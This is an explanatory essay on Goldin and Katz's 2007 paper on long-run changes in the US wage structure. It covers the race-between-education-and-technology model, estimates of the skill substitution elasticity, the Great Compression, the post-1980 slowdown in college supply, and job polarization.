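# Goldin and Katz's "Long-Run Changes in the Wage Structure: Narrowing, Widening, Polarizing"

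## The paper's question, measures and model

A country's wage structure is the pattern of pay across its workers, including how much more the best-paid earn than those in the middle, those in the middle than the worst-paid, and college graduates than high school graduates. In the United States, these gaps narrowed during the first half of the twentieth century, held fairly steady in the 1950s and 1960s, and widened quickly from about 1980. Family incomes also became more unequal. Between 1973 and 2005, the incomes of the poorest fifth of families barely grew, while those of the top 5 percent grew more than three times as fast as those of the middle fifth. In *Long-Run Changes in the Wage Structure* (2007), Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz set out to explain these changes.

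Goldin and Katz wrote the paper for the September 6 and 7, 2007 meeting of the Brookings Panel on Economic Activity, a regular gathering of economists. They released a working-paper version, *Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure* (2007), that November. The final text is on pages 135 to 165 of the panel's journal, the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. Most of its long-run numbers come from a book they were then finishing. In March they had circulated the book's central chapter under what became the book's title, *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007), and that chapter contains much of the technical detail missing from the Brookings paper.

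Goldin and Katz asked why American wages became so much more unequal after 1980. They answered that employers' demand for educated workers had been growing for a century and grew no faster after 1980 than in the two decades before, but the schooling of native-born Americans began to rise more slowly. As a result, they argued, graduates became scarcer relative to demand and their pay rose relative to other workers' pay. They added that from the late 1980s, computers and offshoring shifted demand away from middle-wage work, so the gap kept widening in the upper half of the distribution but stopped widening in the lower half. A popular explanation at the time instead emphasized a computer-driven acceleration in the demand for skill.

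### Measuring the gaps

Economists usually measure wage gaps in natural logarithms. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the log wage, which is close to 1 percent. The two measures are nearly equal for small gaps but diverge for large ones. A wage 5 log points above another is 5.1 percent higher, while a wage 40 log points above is 49 percent higher. Logs are useful because the gaps can be added. If the worker at the 90th percentile earns $40 an hour, the median worker $20 and the worker at the 10th percentile $10, the 90-50 and 50-10 gaps are each 69.3 log points, and the 90-10 gap is their sum, 138.6.

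Goldin and Katz report that the log 90-10 gap in weekly pay among American full-time workers rose from 1.33 in 1980 to 1.59 in 2005. The worker at the 90th percentile earned 3.8 times as much as the worker at the 10th in 1980 and 4.9 times as much in 2005. The gap grew by 40 log points among men and 40 among women, but only 26 overall, because women's pay was catching up with men's over the same years.

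The college wage premium is the difference in log wages between workers with at least a bachelor's degree and workers with exactly a high school diploma. It was 0.313 in 1950, meaning that college graduates earned about 37 percent more, and 0.618 in 2005, or about 86 percent more. Goldin and Katz weight bachelor's and advanced degrees by their 1980 shares of employment, so the premium cannot rise merely because more graduates earn advanced degrees.

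Goldin and Katz focus mostly on the premium because they estimate that widening pay differences between education levels account for most of the rise in inequality after 1980. But the premium is a poor measure of inequality over shorter periods. In the 1970s it fell, while the spread of pay among men of the same age and schooling rose or stayed flat, depending on the survey.

### Where the numbers come from

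From 1963 on, the data are good. Every March, the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, collects people's earnings for the previous year. Goldin and Katz use it to follow the weekly pay of those who worked at least 35 hours a week for at least 40 weeks. For hourly wages, they use other samples from the same survey, which begin in 1973. After the mid-1980s, inequality among workers of the same age and education kept growing in the weekly data but stopped growing in the hourly data. Goldin and Katz attribute the difference partly to bonuses, which the March survey probably captures better.

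Household surveys also measure the highest earnings poorly, and the paper is mainly about the bottom 99 percent of earners. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, whose tax-return figures Goldin and Katz cite, found that the top 1 percent's share of wage income rose from 6.43 percent in 1980 to 11.62 percent in 2005.

Federal censuses carry the series back to 1940, when the census first collected information on schooling. Before that, no national sample covers the whole wage distribution, so for 1915 Goldin and Katz rely on an Iowa state census that recorded both earnings and education. In the companion chapter, they estimate that the return to a year of college for young Iowa men was 14.8 log points in 1915 and 11.5 in 1940. To get a national figure for 1915, they scale that drop up to a fall of 14 log points in the college premium and add it to the 1940 national premium of 0.498, which gives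 0.638. They leave out women because unpaid family work made women's returns hard to measure, and older men because they doubted what "college" had meant for earlier generations.

The splice assumes that the premium fell as fast across the country as it did in Iowa. Iowa was not typical. In 1915, 14.6 percent of its workforce had at least a high school diploma, compared with fewer than 12 percent nationally, and it had a smaller share of immigrants.

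For 1890 to 1940, Goldin and Katz also collected the partial series they could find on the spread of pay within manufacturing industries and on the wages of clerks, professors, engineers and craftsmen relative to those of less skilled workers. These series support their account of the early narrowing but are not part of the formal model. The model starts in 1915, the first year for which they could compute reasonably comparable figures for both the returns to education and the supply of educated workers. Their conclusions about 1890 to 1915 rest on occupational pay and on a rougher calculation that uses a key parameter from the later period.

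### A race between supply and demand

Goldin and Katz treat the college premium as the outcome of a race between education, which increases the supply of skilled workers, and technology, which increases the demand for them. They trace the idea to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen in 1974 and the American Richard Freeman in 1975. The paper's equations come from *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992), in which Katz and Kevin Murphy applied them to 25 years of survey data.

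The model economy has two kinds of labor. Skilled labor, LS, consists of college equivalents, meaning college graduates plus half of those with some college. Everyone else makes up unskilled labor, LU, the high school equivalents. Goldin and Katz count both in efficiency units, so that an hour of work from a group that typically earns twice as much counts double. The two kinds of labor together produce output Q:

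Q = [α(a·LS)^ρ + (1 − α)(b·LU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b stand for the productivity of skilled and unskilled workers, and α can be read as the share of work activities done by skilled workers. ρ determines how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). They call this a constant-elasticity production function because σ does not change with the quantities of labor. If σ is 1.64, a 1 percent rise in graduates' relative wage leads employers to cut their relative employment of graduates by 1.64 percent.

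The next step is an assumption about pay: each worker earns his or her marginal product, the output that one more worker of that kind would add. Differentiating Q with respect to LS and LU and dividing one result by the other gives the wage ratio:

wS/wU = [α/(1 − α)] · (a/b)^ρ · (LS/LU)^(ρ − 1)

Taking logs, and gathering the technology terms into a single quantity D, leaves the equation on which the paper runs:

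ln(wS/wU) = (1/σ)[D − ln(LS/LU)], with D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b)

The term in square brackets represents the race between relative demand D and relative supply. If both grow by the same amount, the premium does not change. If supply grows by 10 log points more than demand, the premium falls by 10/σ log points.

In this notation, skill-biased technological change is a rise in α or in a/b, though a rise in a/b counts only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, making graduates more productive lowers the relative demand for them, because employers need fewer of them for the same work and cannot easily find other uses for the rest.

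The model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that wages equal marginal products, so the equation has no separate term for unions, minimum wages or wartime pay controls, and D includes their effects unless the economist adjusts for them separately. The second is that the supply of each kind of worker is given in the short run. This is fairly reasonable for college graduates, because anyone drawn into college by a high premium this year will not graduate for several years.

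### Estimating the elasticity

Goldin and Katz can measure the premium and relative supply directly, but they must estimate σ. To do so, in the companion chapter they regress the premium on relative supply, using 47 observations from 1914, 1939, 1949, 1959 and every year from 1963 to 2005. As a proxy for demand, they use a smooth time trend whose slope changes after 1959 and again after 1992. They also adjust for 1949, when they estimate that the aftermath of wartime wage-setting and strong unions, or a temporary shift in demand, lowered the premium by about 14 log points.

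The coefficient on supply is −0.61, so a 10 percent increase in the relative supply of college equivalents lowers college graduates' wages relative to those of high school graduates by 6.1 percent. A premium of 60 log points, for example, would fall to about 54. The coefficient also implies that σ is 1/0.61, or 1.64.

The standard error on the coefficient behind the σ estimate of 1.64 is 0.065, which taken at face value puts σ between about 1.4 and 2.1. The true range is probably wider, because each year's premium depends heavily on the previous year's and only four of the observations come from before 1963. Katz and Murphy had obtained 1.41 by the same method and said they were "somewhat skeptical" of any estimate from 25 observations of that kind. The method is also somewhat circular, because Goldin and Katz assume a path for demand to estimate σ and then use σ to work out the path of demand.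 When they let the trend change slope after 1949 instead of 1959, and drop the 1949 adjustment, σ becomes 1.84.

Goldin and Katz defend their figure by citing a large literature whose estimates of σ typically fall between 1 and 2.5. That range is now in dispute. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) pooled the published estimates and corrected them for two distortions. Publication bias, the tendency of strong results to reach print, exaggerates the effect of supply on wages, while errors in measuring supply shrink it. They found that publication bias is the larger of the two and that the corrected estimates imply a mean σ of 4, with a lower bound of 2. Yet an earlier working paper by the same four economists, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, corrected for the same two biases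 and put σ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. Because the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual range, it is fair to doubt that the range is settled, though they give little reason to prefer any particular number.

The dispute over σ matters because one of the Brookings paper's main conclusions, that demand grew no faster after 1980 than between 1960 and 1980, depends on it. With the paper's own figures for wages and supply, the equation supports this conclusion only if σ is below about 1.8. The conclusion holds narrowly at 1.64, but at 4 the equation implies that demand growth accelerated sharply, which makes the popular explanation based on computers much more plausible.

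### What stands behind D

Nobody observes D directly, but for any value of σ, rearranging the equation gives D = ln(LS/LU) + σ ln(wS/wU). The resulting series fits the data perfectly because it is calculated to make the equation true. It could reflect new technology, foreign trade, weaker unions or all of these at once, so attributing it to technology requires other evidence.

It is hard to dispute that relative demand (D) grew, whatever the reason. Between 1950 and 2005, college equivalents rose from 12.4 to 46.2 percent of employment, while the college premium nearly doubled in log terms. If D had stayed constant, the growth in supply the paper reports would have cut the premium by about 100 log points, assuming an elasticity of 1.64. College graduates would then have earned roughly half as much as high school graduates.

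The best evidence that technology was behind the growth in demand for more-educated workers comes from within industries. Goldin and Katz report that, in the decades before the paper, these workers made up a growing share of employment in narrowly defined industries and even individual establishments, although their relative wages were rising sharply. Employers whose methods had not changed would have hired fewer of them as their wages rose. The move of jobs from factories to offices can't account for most of the growth either, because Katz and Murphy found that measured shifts in the mix of industries and occupations explained only about a third of the demand growth their model implied for 1963 to 1987.

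Firms and industries that adopted new technologies, did more research or used more capital also employed more educated workers. Goldin and Katz point to the same association when factories electrified early in the twentieth century and when computers arrived toward its end. They concede that offshoring less-skilled jobs might produce a similar pattern, but the shift toward educated workers was also large in sectors with little or no visible trade or outsourcing.

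This is a reasonable case for technology as the main force, though much of the evidence is correlational. Firms that already employ many educated people may find new equipment easier to adopt, in which case the skills came before the technology. The evidence also doesn't measure technology's share of D in any particular decade. This matters most for the 1940s and the 1980s, when unions and government wage policy were also changing.

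## Why wage gaps narrowed before 1950 and widened after 1980

### The high school movement

At the start of the twentieth century, white-collar work paid far better than manual work, and few Americans had the schooling for it. High school graduates made up about 4 percent of the labor force in 1890 and 5.4 percent in 1910. The economist Paul Douglas later described the clerks of the 1890s as something of a "non-competing group", sheltered from competition from less educated workers.

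Public high schools spread quickly from about 1910, in what historians call the high school movement. By 1930, high school graduates made up 12.3 percent of the labor force. The pay advantage of white-collar workers, which had barely changed between 1890 and 1910, fell by 25.7 log points over the next two decades. Goldin and Katz calculated that figure from the pay of clerks, associate professors and starting engineers. The advantage fell most for male clerks, by 37.9 log points.

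Douglas had offered three explanations: office machines had made clerical work less skilled, immigration had fallen, and schools were producing more qualified applicants. Goldin and Katz found that the third mattered most. The supply of high school graduates relative to non-graduates grew by 31.5 log points between 1890 and 1910 and by 89.9 between 1910 and 1930. With an elasticity of 1.64, demand must have grown by 89.9 − 1.64 × 25.7, or about 48 log points, in the second period. Demand grew more slowly in the first period, when it just kept pace with supply, so it is hard to argue that machines were making education less useful. Pay also fell almost as much in white-collar jobs that machines had hardly changed.

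Changes in immigration contributed little to the growth in the relative supply of graduates. The foreign-born share of the workforce fell from about 22 percent in 1910 to 16 percent in 1930. If it had stayed at 22 percent, the relative supply of graduates would still have grown by 85.2 log points.

The demand figure is rough because the elasticity comes mostly from later data on college workers. If the elasticity were above about 2.3, demand growth would have slowed after 1910. But supply growth nearly tripled whatever the elasticity, and other pay gaps were also shrinking, including the one between skilled and less skilled manual workers.

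The same pattern holds for college-educated workers over a longer period. From 1915 to 1980, their relative supply grew by 3.19 percent a year and relative demand by 2.57 percent. The difference, divided by 1.64, implies that the college premium fell by 0.38 log points a year, or about 25 log points in all.

### The Great Compression

Wage gaps narrowed fastest in the 1940s. Goldin and Margo (1992) named the episode in *The Great Compression* and found that the log 90-10 wage gap among men fell from 1.45 in 1940 to 1.06 in 1950. A man at the 90th percentile earned 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th in 1940, and 2.9 times as much in 1950. Goldin and Katz put the fall at 35 log points, using the weekly pay of full-time workers. Pay differences shrank between education levels, occupations and levels of experience, and also among workers who were alike in these respects.

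The college wage premium fell by 1.86 log points a year in the 1940s, more than supply and demand can easily explain. The relative supply of college workers grew by 2.69 percent a year, so the model implies that relative demand for them shrank by 0.36 percent a year, after decades of growth. For the 1950s, it implies that demand grew by 4.60 percent a year. Goldin and Katz think the negative figure probably reflects wartime wage-setting and a surge in union membership, and that part of the 1950s rebound occurred as these forces weakened. Averaged over both decades, demand grew by 2.12 percent a year, close to the 1.90 percent of 1915 to 1940.

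The main wartime institution was the National War Labor Board, which the government created in 1942 to settle labor disputes. According to Levy and Temin's *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* (2007), the board effectively froze wages for the rest of the war and made them more uniform. Goldin and Margo attributed some of the wage compression to the war and the board, but much of it to rising demand for unskilled labor while the number of educated workers was growing.

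Levy and Temin credit strong unions, a high minimum wage and high taxes on top incomes for keeping the gaps narrow after the controls ended. In their companion chapter, Goldin and Katz argue instead that more basic changes in education and technology must have been important, since the narrower wage structure outlasted the institutions of the 1940s. The persistence of narrow gaps fits both explanations, because strong unions and a better-educated workforce both outlasted the war. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) still treats the causes and timing as open questions, including whether pay rose at the bottom or lagged at the top.

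### How much of the widening came from education

Goldin and Katz ran a simulation to measure how much the rising value of education contributed to inequality after 1980. They first estimated the returns to schooling in 1980 and 2005, adjusting for experience, sex, race and region. The return to a year of school up to twelfth grade rose only slightly, from 6.3 to 7.2 log points. The return to a year of college rose from 7.6 to 12.9, and the return to a year of postgraduate study from 7.3 to 14.2.

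Goldin and Katz then recalculated each worker's 1980 wage using the 2005 returns. A high school graduate gains 0.9 log points for each of 12 years of schooling, or 10.8 in total. A college graduate gains another 5.3 for each of four more years, which widens the gap between the two by 21.2 log points. They also recalculated 2005 wages using the 1980 returns and averaged the two results.

The variance of log hourly wages, a measure of their overall spread, rose from 0.248 in 1980 to 0.329 in 2005. Higher returns to schooling account for 65 percent of that increase. They also account for about 55 percent of the growth in the hourly 90-10 gap, or 13.3 of 24.1 log points. Almost all of this effect comes from college and postgraduate education.

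The share of the increase in variance is 62 percent for men alone and 37 percent for women alone. The figure for men and women combined can be higher than both because women's pay was catching up with men's, which held down the total increase in inequality. Thomas Lemieux, whose work Goldin and Katz cite, used a different method and attributed 55 percent of the rise among men between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s to higher returns to education after high school.

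The simulation is an accounting exercise that measures how much of the growth in inequality came from rising returns to education, but it doesn't explain why those returns rose. The result also depends on the period. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) found that rising returns to education accounted for a much smaller share of the growth in inequality after 2000.

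### The slowdown in supply

Goldin and Katz compare the growth of supply and demand in different periods to explain why education paid more. The table gives their estimates in log points per year. The demand figures assume an elasticity of 1.64.

| Period | College premium | Relative supply | Relative demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1915–40 | −0.56 | 2.82 | 1.90 |
| 1940–50 | −1.86 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
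| 1950–60 | 0.83 | 3.23 | 4.60 |
| 1960–70 | 0.69 | 2.86 | 4.00 |
| 1970–80 | −0.74 | 4.91 | 3.69 |
| 1980–90 | 1.51 | 2.69 | 5.18 |
| 1990–2005 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| **1960–80** | −0.02 | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| **1980–2005** | 0.90 | 2.27 | 3.76 |

Goldin and Katz base their argument on the last two rows. Between 1960 and 1980, supply and demand grew at almost the same rate and the premium hardly changed. After 1980, demand grew slightly more slowly than before, but supply growth dropped from 3.89 to 2.27 percent a year. If supply had kept growing at its old rate, the premium would have changed by (3.76 − 3.89)/1.64, or about −0.08 log points a year. Over 25 years it would have fallen by 2 log points, but it actually rose by more than 22.

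Supply growth slowed by 1.62 percentage points. Goldin and Katz attribute 1.40 points of the slowdown (86 percent) to native-born workers and 0.22 points (14 percent) to immigration. Immigration had a small effect because recent immigrants were common at both ends of the education range. In 2005, 17 percent of them had fewer than nine years of schooling, compared with less than 1 percent of native-born Americans, but they were also more likely than the native-born to hold an advanced degree.

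Most of the slowdown among native-born workers, 0.97 points, came from smaller gains in schooling from one generation to the next. Americans born in 1900 averaged 8.49 years of school and those born in 1950 averaged 13.16, a gain of 0.93 years per decade. Those born in 1975 averaged only 0.74 years more than those born in 1950, a gain of 0.30 years per decade. The remaining 0.43 points came from the smaller size of the generations that followed the baby boom. The baby boomers had added many young, relatively educated workers to the labor force in the 1960s and 1970s.

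Dividing 0.97 by 1.64 gives 0.59, so slower gains in schooling explain 0.59 of the 0.90 log points by which the premium rose each year, or about two-thirds of the rise. The finding that slower supply growth explains the whole rise also includes immigration and the end of the baby boom's effect.

### Why schooling did not respond

At the Brookings meeting, the economist Gary Burtless asked why men had not noticed the higher pay of college graduates and stayed in school longer. Men were accumulating about as much schooling between the ages of 16 and 24 as they had in 1979. The puzzle was less clear for women, and Robert Hall suggested that they might see fewer good careers open to them without a degree. Katz replied that girls had always done better in school than boys, and that this was becoming a bigger problem for men as well-paid jobs for people with little education disappeared. He wondered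 whether low self-control was partly to blame and whether stricter compulsory schooling rules might help.

Goldin and Katz doubt that growth in schooling slowed because Americans had reached a natural limit. In 2004 the high school graduation rate was 75 percent in the United States, compared with 83 percent in the European Union, and studies found that people who stayed in school because of financial aid or compulsory schooling laws still gained substantially. Goldin and Katz recommend better preparation for poor children and more financial support for students who are ready for college. These remedies are plausible, but the paper does not measure how much poor preparation or lack of money contributed to the slowdown, so its explanation is incomplete.

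According to the published summary, Robert Lawrence, another economist at the meeting, cited the "lack of decline" in the high school premium as a sign that immigrants had not substantially lowered the wages of less educated native-born workers. As recorded, this inference is backwards, because immigrants who competed mainly with high school dropouts would lower dropouts' pay and so raise the premium for finishing high school. That premium did rise slightly, by 0.24 log points a year from 1980 to 2005. Goldin and Katz attribute 43 percent of that increase to immigration, but only 10 percent of the rise in the college premium.

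### Does the result depend on the elasticity and the dates?

The conclusion that slower supply growth mattered is less sensitive to the assumed elasticity than the conclusion that demand growth did not accelerate. With an elasticity of 2.5, the top of the range Goldin and Katz cite, implied demand growth rises from 3.84 percent a year in 1960–80 to 4.52 percent in 1980–2005. Slower supply growth then explains about 70 percent of the premium's shift from no growth to rapid growth. With Havranek and colleagues' mean estimate of 4, it explains about 44 percent.

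Goldin and Katz ran their own check in the companion chapter, using a slightly different measure of supply and elasticities of 1.4, 1.64 and 1.84. Demand growth slowed after 1980 with all three elasticities. But these values cover only the lower half of the range they cite, so the check provides little evidence about what happens if employers can replace graduates more easily.

The choice of dates matters at least as much. The average for 1980 to 2005 combines the 1980s, when demand grew 5.18 percent a year, the fastest of any decade in the table, with the next 15 years, when it grew 2.81 percent a year. About two-thirds of the rise in the premium came in the 1980s. Slower supply growth explains about 60 percent of the premium's shift from falling in the 1970s to rising in the 1980s, and faster demand growth explains the rest.

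The supply explanation looks much weaker when the 1980s are compared with the 1960s. Supply grew almost as fast in the 1980s (2.69 percent a year) as in the 1960s (2.86 percent), yet the premium rose more than twice as fast in the 1980s. In the model, demand accounts for almost all of the difference. The large fall in supply growth between 1960–80 and 1980–2005 is therefore due in large part to unusually fast growth in the 1970s. The long record gives Goldin and Katz some support, since supply grew more slowly after 1990 than in any earlier period in the table. Their explanation works well for 1980–2005 as a whole, but something else probably helped push up the premium in the 1980s.

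### Unions, minimum wages and bargaining power

Computers could have widened wage gaps after 1980, but so could weaker protection for workers without degrees. Inflation eroded the federal minimum wage throughout the 1980s, and union membership fell steeply. In the model, the effects of both changes would appear as greater demand for skill.

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, tested the institutional explanation by reweighting survey data to estimate how different factors had changed the distribution of wages. They found that the falling minimum wage and the decline of unions accounted for a significant share of the rise in inequality between 1979 and 1988, though supply and demand were also important. The minimum wage mattered most for women and unions for men.

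Later work suggests that unions and minimum wages affected the pay of more workers than those who belonged to a union or earned the minimum. A minimum wage can raise pay just above it, and the threat of unionization can lead nonunion employers to pay more. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, estimated both effects for 1979 to 2017. Including the threat effect doubled the contribution of union decline to inequality among men. When they included the effect on pay just above the minimum, the falling minimum wage explained two-thirds of the rise in inequality at the bottom of the female wage distribution. This is strong evidence about low-paid workers, but the minimum wage is less likely to explain why the pay gap between college graduates and workers in the middle widened.

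Levy and Temin trace the shared growth of the postwar decades to a set of institutions they call the Treaty of Detroit, after a 1950 contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The contract tied pay to the cost of living and added a yearly raise meant to give workers a share of productivity gains. Many other employers, including some without unions, offered similar terms. Levy and Temin argue that this system collapsed after Congress failed to pass labor law reform in 1978 and President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. High interest rates and a strong dollar then hurt the manufacturers whose workers were most likely to belong to unions. Between 1979 and 1985, the unionized share of male high school graduates fell from 44 to 32 percent.

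Levy and Temin present evidence of changes that the college premium does not capture. Between 1980 and 2005, the compensation of the typical full-time worker fell from about 60 to 43 percent of average output per worker. Even the typical male college graduate's pay fell behind productivity. Pay also diverged among people with similar schooling. New lawyers at leading Wall Street firms earned 14 percent more than the typical young man with postgraduate education in 1967 and 120 percent more in 2005. Levy and Temin accept that technology and trade affected wages, but argue that weaker institutions amplified the effects. They conclude that more education alone would not restore broadly shared growth.

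The account is persuasive on the pay of ordinary workers relative to productivity, but less so on the college premium. The premium rose by 0.69 log points a year in the 1960s, when the postwar system was still strong, and fell in the 1970s as large numbers of graduates entered the labor market. Supply and demand explain both changes more directly.

Goldin and Katz accept part of the institutional explanation. They say weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage may have contributed to the rapid demand growth their model implies for the 1980s. In the companion chapter, they also argue that union contracts held the premium down in the late 1970s. Many contracts guaranteed raises in line with inflation and expected productivity growth, and these raises continued after productivity growth slowed in 1973. Levy made the related point at the Brookings meeting that existing institutions, combined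 with rapid cost-of-living increases, had raised labor's share of income in the 1970s, and that deregulation then pushed it back down by amplifying other market and technological changes.

If institutions did make the premium unusually low in 1980, Goldin and Katz's model would understate demand growth before 1980 and overstate it afterward. This would strengthen their claim that demand did not accelerate. But part of the later rise in the premium would then be a recovery from that low point, so slower growth in schooling would explain less of the rise.

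## Polarization since the late 1980s and the role of computers

In the late 1980s, wage inequality stopped growing in the lower half of the distribution but continued to grow in the upper half. Goldin and Katz attribute this split mainly to a change in the kind of work employers wanted done. Slower growth in the supply of graduates helps explain why the college premium rose after 1980, but it does not explain the split.

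### The break around 1987

From 1979 to 1987, hourly wages spread out in both halves of the distribution. The 90-10 gap grew by 18 log points, so wages at the 90th percentile rose about 20 percent relative to wages at the 10th. After 1987, the top kept pulling away from both the middle and the bottom, and the 90-50 gap rose steadily. But low-wage workers gained slightly on the middle, and the 50-10 gap was 4 log points smaller in 2005 than in 1987.

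Brooks Pierce, whose work Goldin and Katz cite, found the same pattern when he counted benefits as well as wages. Between 1984 and 1996, the 90-50 gap in total hourly compensation rose by 10.8 log points and the 50-10 gap fell by 4.0. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because rising health insurance costs held down cash wages in the middle.

Pay also diverged among college graduates, which the two-group model of supply and demand cannot explain. The model treats one college-educated worker as a fixed multiple of another, so the ratio of their wages should stay roughly constant. Autor, Katz and Kearney, in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, found that this assumption fit the data fairly well until 1987. But between 1988 and 2005, the pay of men with postgraduate education rose 14.2 log points more than that of men with only a bachelor's degree.

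The narrowing at the bottom is less certain than the widening at the top. When Autor and colleagues measured men and women separately from 1989 to 2005, the 50-10 gap rose by 2.1 log points among men and 2.8 among women. The workforce became older and better educated over those years, and pay varies more among such workers. When they held the mix of ages and schooling fixed, the men's 50-10 gap fell by 6.4 to 12.6 log points, depending on which year's mix they used. The men's 90-50 gap still rose by 9.2 to 13.5 log points, compared with 14.2 without the adjustment.

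Katz (2010), in his *Comment on "What Do We Really Know about Changes in Wage Inequality?"*, objected to part of this kind of adjustment, arguing that if more schooling itself makes people's pay more varied, holding schooling fixed removes a real source of inequality. Lower-half inequality was no longer growing quickly, but whether it fell depends on the method.

### Which tasks computers took over

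Goldin and Katz base their explanation on a 2003 framework by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. It describes work by the tasks people do instead of the degrees they hold, and explains what happens to each type of task as computing becomes cheaper.

A payroll clerk does mostly routine tasks, such as working out each employee's pay from hours, wage rates and tax tables. Programmers can write those rules into software, so as the price of computing fell, employers bought software and hired fewer clerks. A finance manager does mostly abstract tasks, such as judging whether an investment is worthwhile and persuading colleagues to back it. Computers could not do this work, but they made managers more productive by giving them faster and cheaper information. A cleaner does mostly manual tasks, working around furniture and people in rooms that are never quite the same. This work takes little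 schooling but was very hard to program, so cheaper computing had little direct effect on the demand for cleaners.

This produces polarization because routine work is most common toward the middle. Autor and colleagues combined federal job descriptions with the 1980 census and ranked occupations by their workers' average schooling. Occupations between the 20th and 60th percentiles of that ranking used routine tasks most intensively. Abstract tasks were more important toward the top and manual tasks toward the bottom. Cheaper computing should therefore have reduced demand for workers in the middle relative to those at either end.

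It is less obvious why pay at the bottom should hold up, since displaced clerks could compete for cleaning jobs and drive wages down. Autor and Dorn argue in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* that consumers' preference for variety is part of the explanation. In their account, when automation makes some products cheaper, people want more of those products but also services that are hard to automate, which supports demand for the people who provide them.

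The framework also has to account for the 1980s, when demand rose steadily with skill and the lowest-paid workers lost the most. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006), in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, developed a model of computerization that can produce both this pattern and the later polarization. If the routine tasks in low-wage jobs are easier to computerize than those in better-paid jobs, the first wave of computerization hurts the lowest-paid workers most. As computing gets cheaper, it also replaces routine work in middle-wage jobs, and the losses move there. This is possible, but it assumes that the routine tasks in low-wage jobs were easier to automate, and the model gives no particular reason to expect the change around 1987.

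### Jobs and wages in the 1980s and 1990s

If changes in demand polarized wages, they should have polarized employment too, because higher demand for a type of worker raises both pay and employment. Goldin and Katz tested this by comparing how employment changed across occupations, again ranked by schooling in 1980.

In the 1980s, the least skilled occupations lost a large share of total hours worked, and employment growth rose continuously with skill. In the 1990s, the most skilled quarter of occupations grew quickly, those between about the 30th and 75th percentiles lost share, and the bottom 30 percent held steady or grew. Wage growth followed a similar pattern. It rose steadily with the wage percentile in the 1980s, while in the 1990s it was faster at the top and bottom than in the middle.

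Autor and colleagues found that in both the 1980s and the 1990s, percentiles with 1 log point more wage growth also had about 3 log points more growth in their share of employment. The relationship was statistically strong in the 1980s but fell just short of the usual 5 percent threshold in the 1990s, the decade that matters most for polarization. The comparison is also loose because it matches jobs ranked by schooling with wages ranked by size, so a given percentile does not contain the same people in both rankings.

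Even so, as Katz argued in 2010, the parallel movement of jobs and pay suggests that weaker unions and a lower minimum wage cannot be the whole explanation. Neither would obviously shift both in the same direction along the whole distribution.

Goldin and Katz also looked at pay among people with the same education. Computers should help college graduates in senior professional and management jobs while replacing some of the work of middle managers, which would widen pay differences among graduates. Among high school workers, computers should eliminate many of the better-paid factory and office jobs but have little effect on low-paid service jobs, which would narrow pay differences among them. From 1988 to the early 2000s, pay inequality rose among both male and female college graduates, while among high school workers it changed little or fell.

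These results match the predictions, but none of them measures computer use. Anything else that reduced demand for middle-wage work would produce a similar pattern. Autor and Dorn came closer to isolating the effect of technology by comparing local labor markets. They found that places specializing in routine work adopted more information technology, and that more low-skill workers there moved into service occupations. Their comparison links computers to the shift in jobs more directly than national trends can, although places with a lot of routine work may also have differed in other ways.

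### Offshoring

Offshoring is the most obvious alternative explanation, and Goldin and Katz treat it as a second cause of polarization. Computers made it cheaper to communicate and coordinate across borders, so companies could send more work abroad. Payroll work can be done in another country, but cleaning and construction have to be done on site. Goldin and Katz expected highly skilled workers to benefit from larger international markets.

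At the Brookings meeting, Robert Lawrence questioned this link between outsourcing and technology. He pointed out that companies were also outsourcing high-technology tasks, particularly to India, and that the work ranged from answering phones to writing software. His example weakens the idea that offshoring mainly threatens middle-wage jobs, because writing software is well-paid abstract work that requires judgment and training. Goldin and Katz do not estimate how much offshoring contributed to polarization.

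### Why did inequality slow while computing advanced?

David Card and John DiNardo had raised a broader objection in 2002. Computers kept improving and spreading through the 1990s, yet overall wage inequality grew much more slowly than in the early 1980s. They concluded that the rise in inequality was largely a one-time event, driven mostly by the falling real value of the minimum wage.

The timing also fits the computer explanation poorly at the start of the period. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, cite David Howell's observation that inequality rose most between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had changed most workplaces. Companies already used larger computers for tasks such as payroll, so computing may still have contributed, but a sudden computer revolution is unlikely to have caused the initial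 jump.

Autor and colleagues gave a good answer to the claim that inequality stopped growing. They argued that the slowdown in overall inequality concealed two different trends. Among men, the 90-50 gap grew by about 1 log point a year from 1980 to 2005, with little interruption, and accounted for about 80 percent of the growth in the 90-10 gap. Only the widening in the lower half of the distribution fits the description of a one-time event.

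The task framework does not fully answer the question about computers. In the same article, Autor and colleagues estimated that, with supply held fixed, rising demand for graduates pushed up the college premium by 2.6 log points per year before 1992 and by only 1.8 per year afterward. Allowing for unemployment and the minimum wage did not explain this slowdown. The task framework partly explains it, because computers could raise demand for the most skilled graduates while replacing others in middle management, but it does not predict how large the slowdown should have been.

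### Rival explanations for the top and bottom

The fall in the minimum wage during the 1980s is a strong rival explanation for changes in the lower half of the wage distribution, where the 50-10 gap stopped growing toward the end of that fall. Autor and colleagues accept that it contributed to the widening at the bottom.

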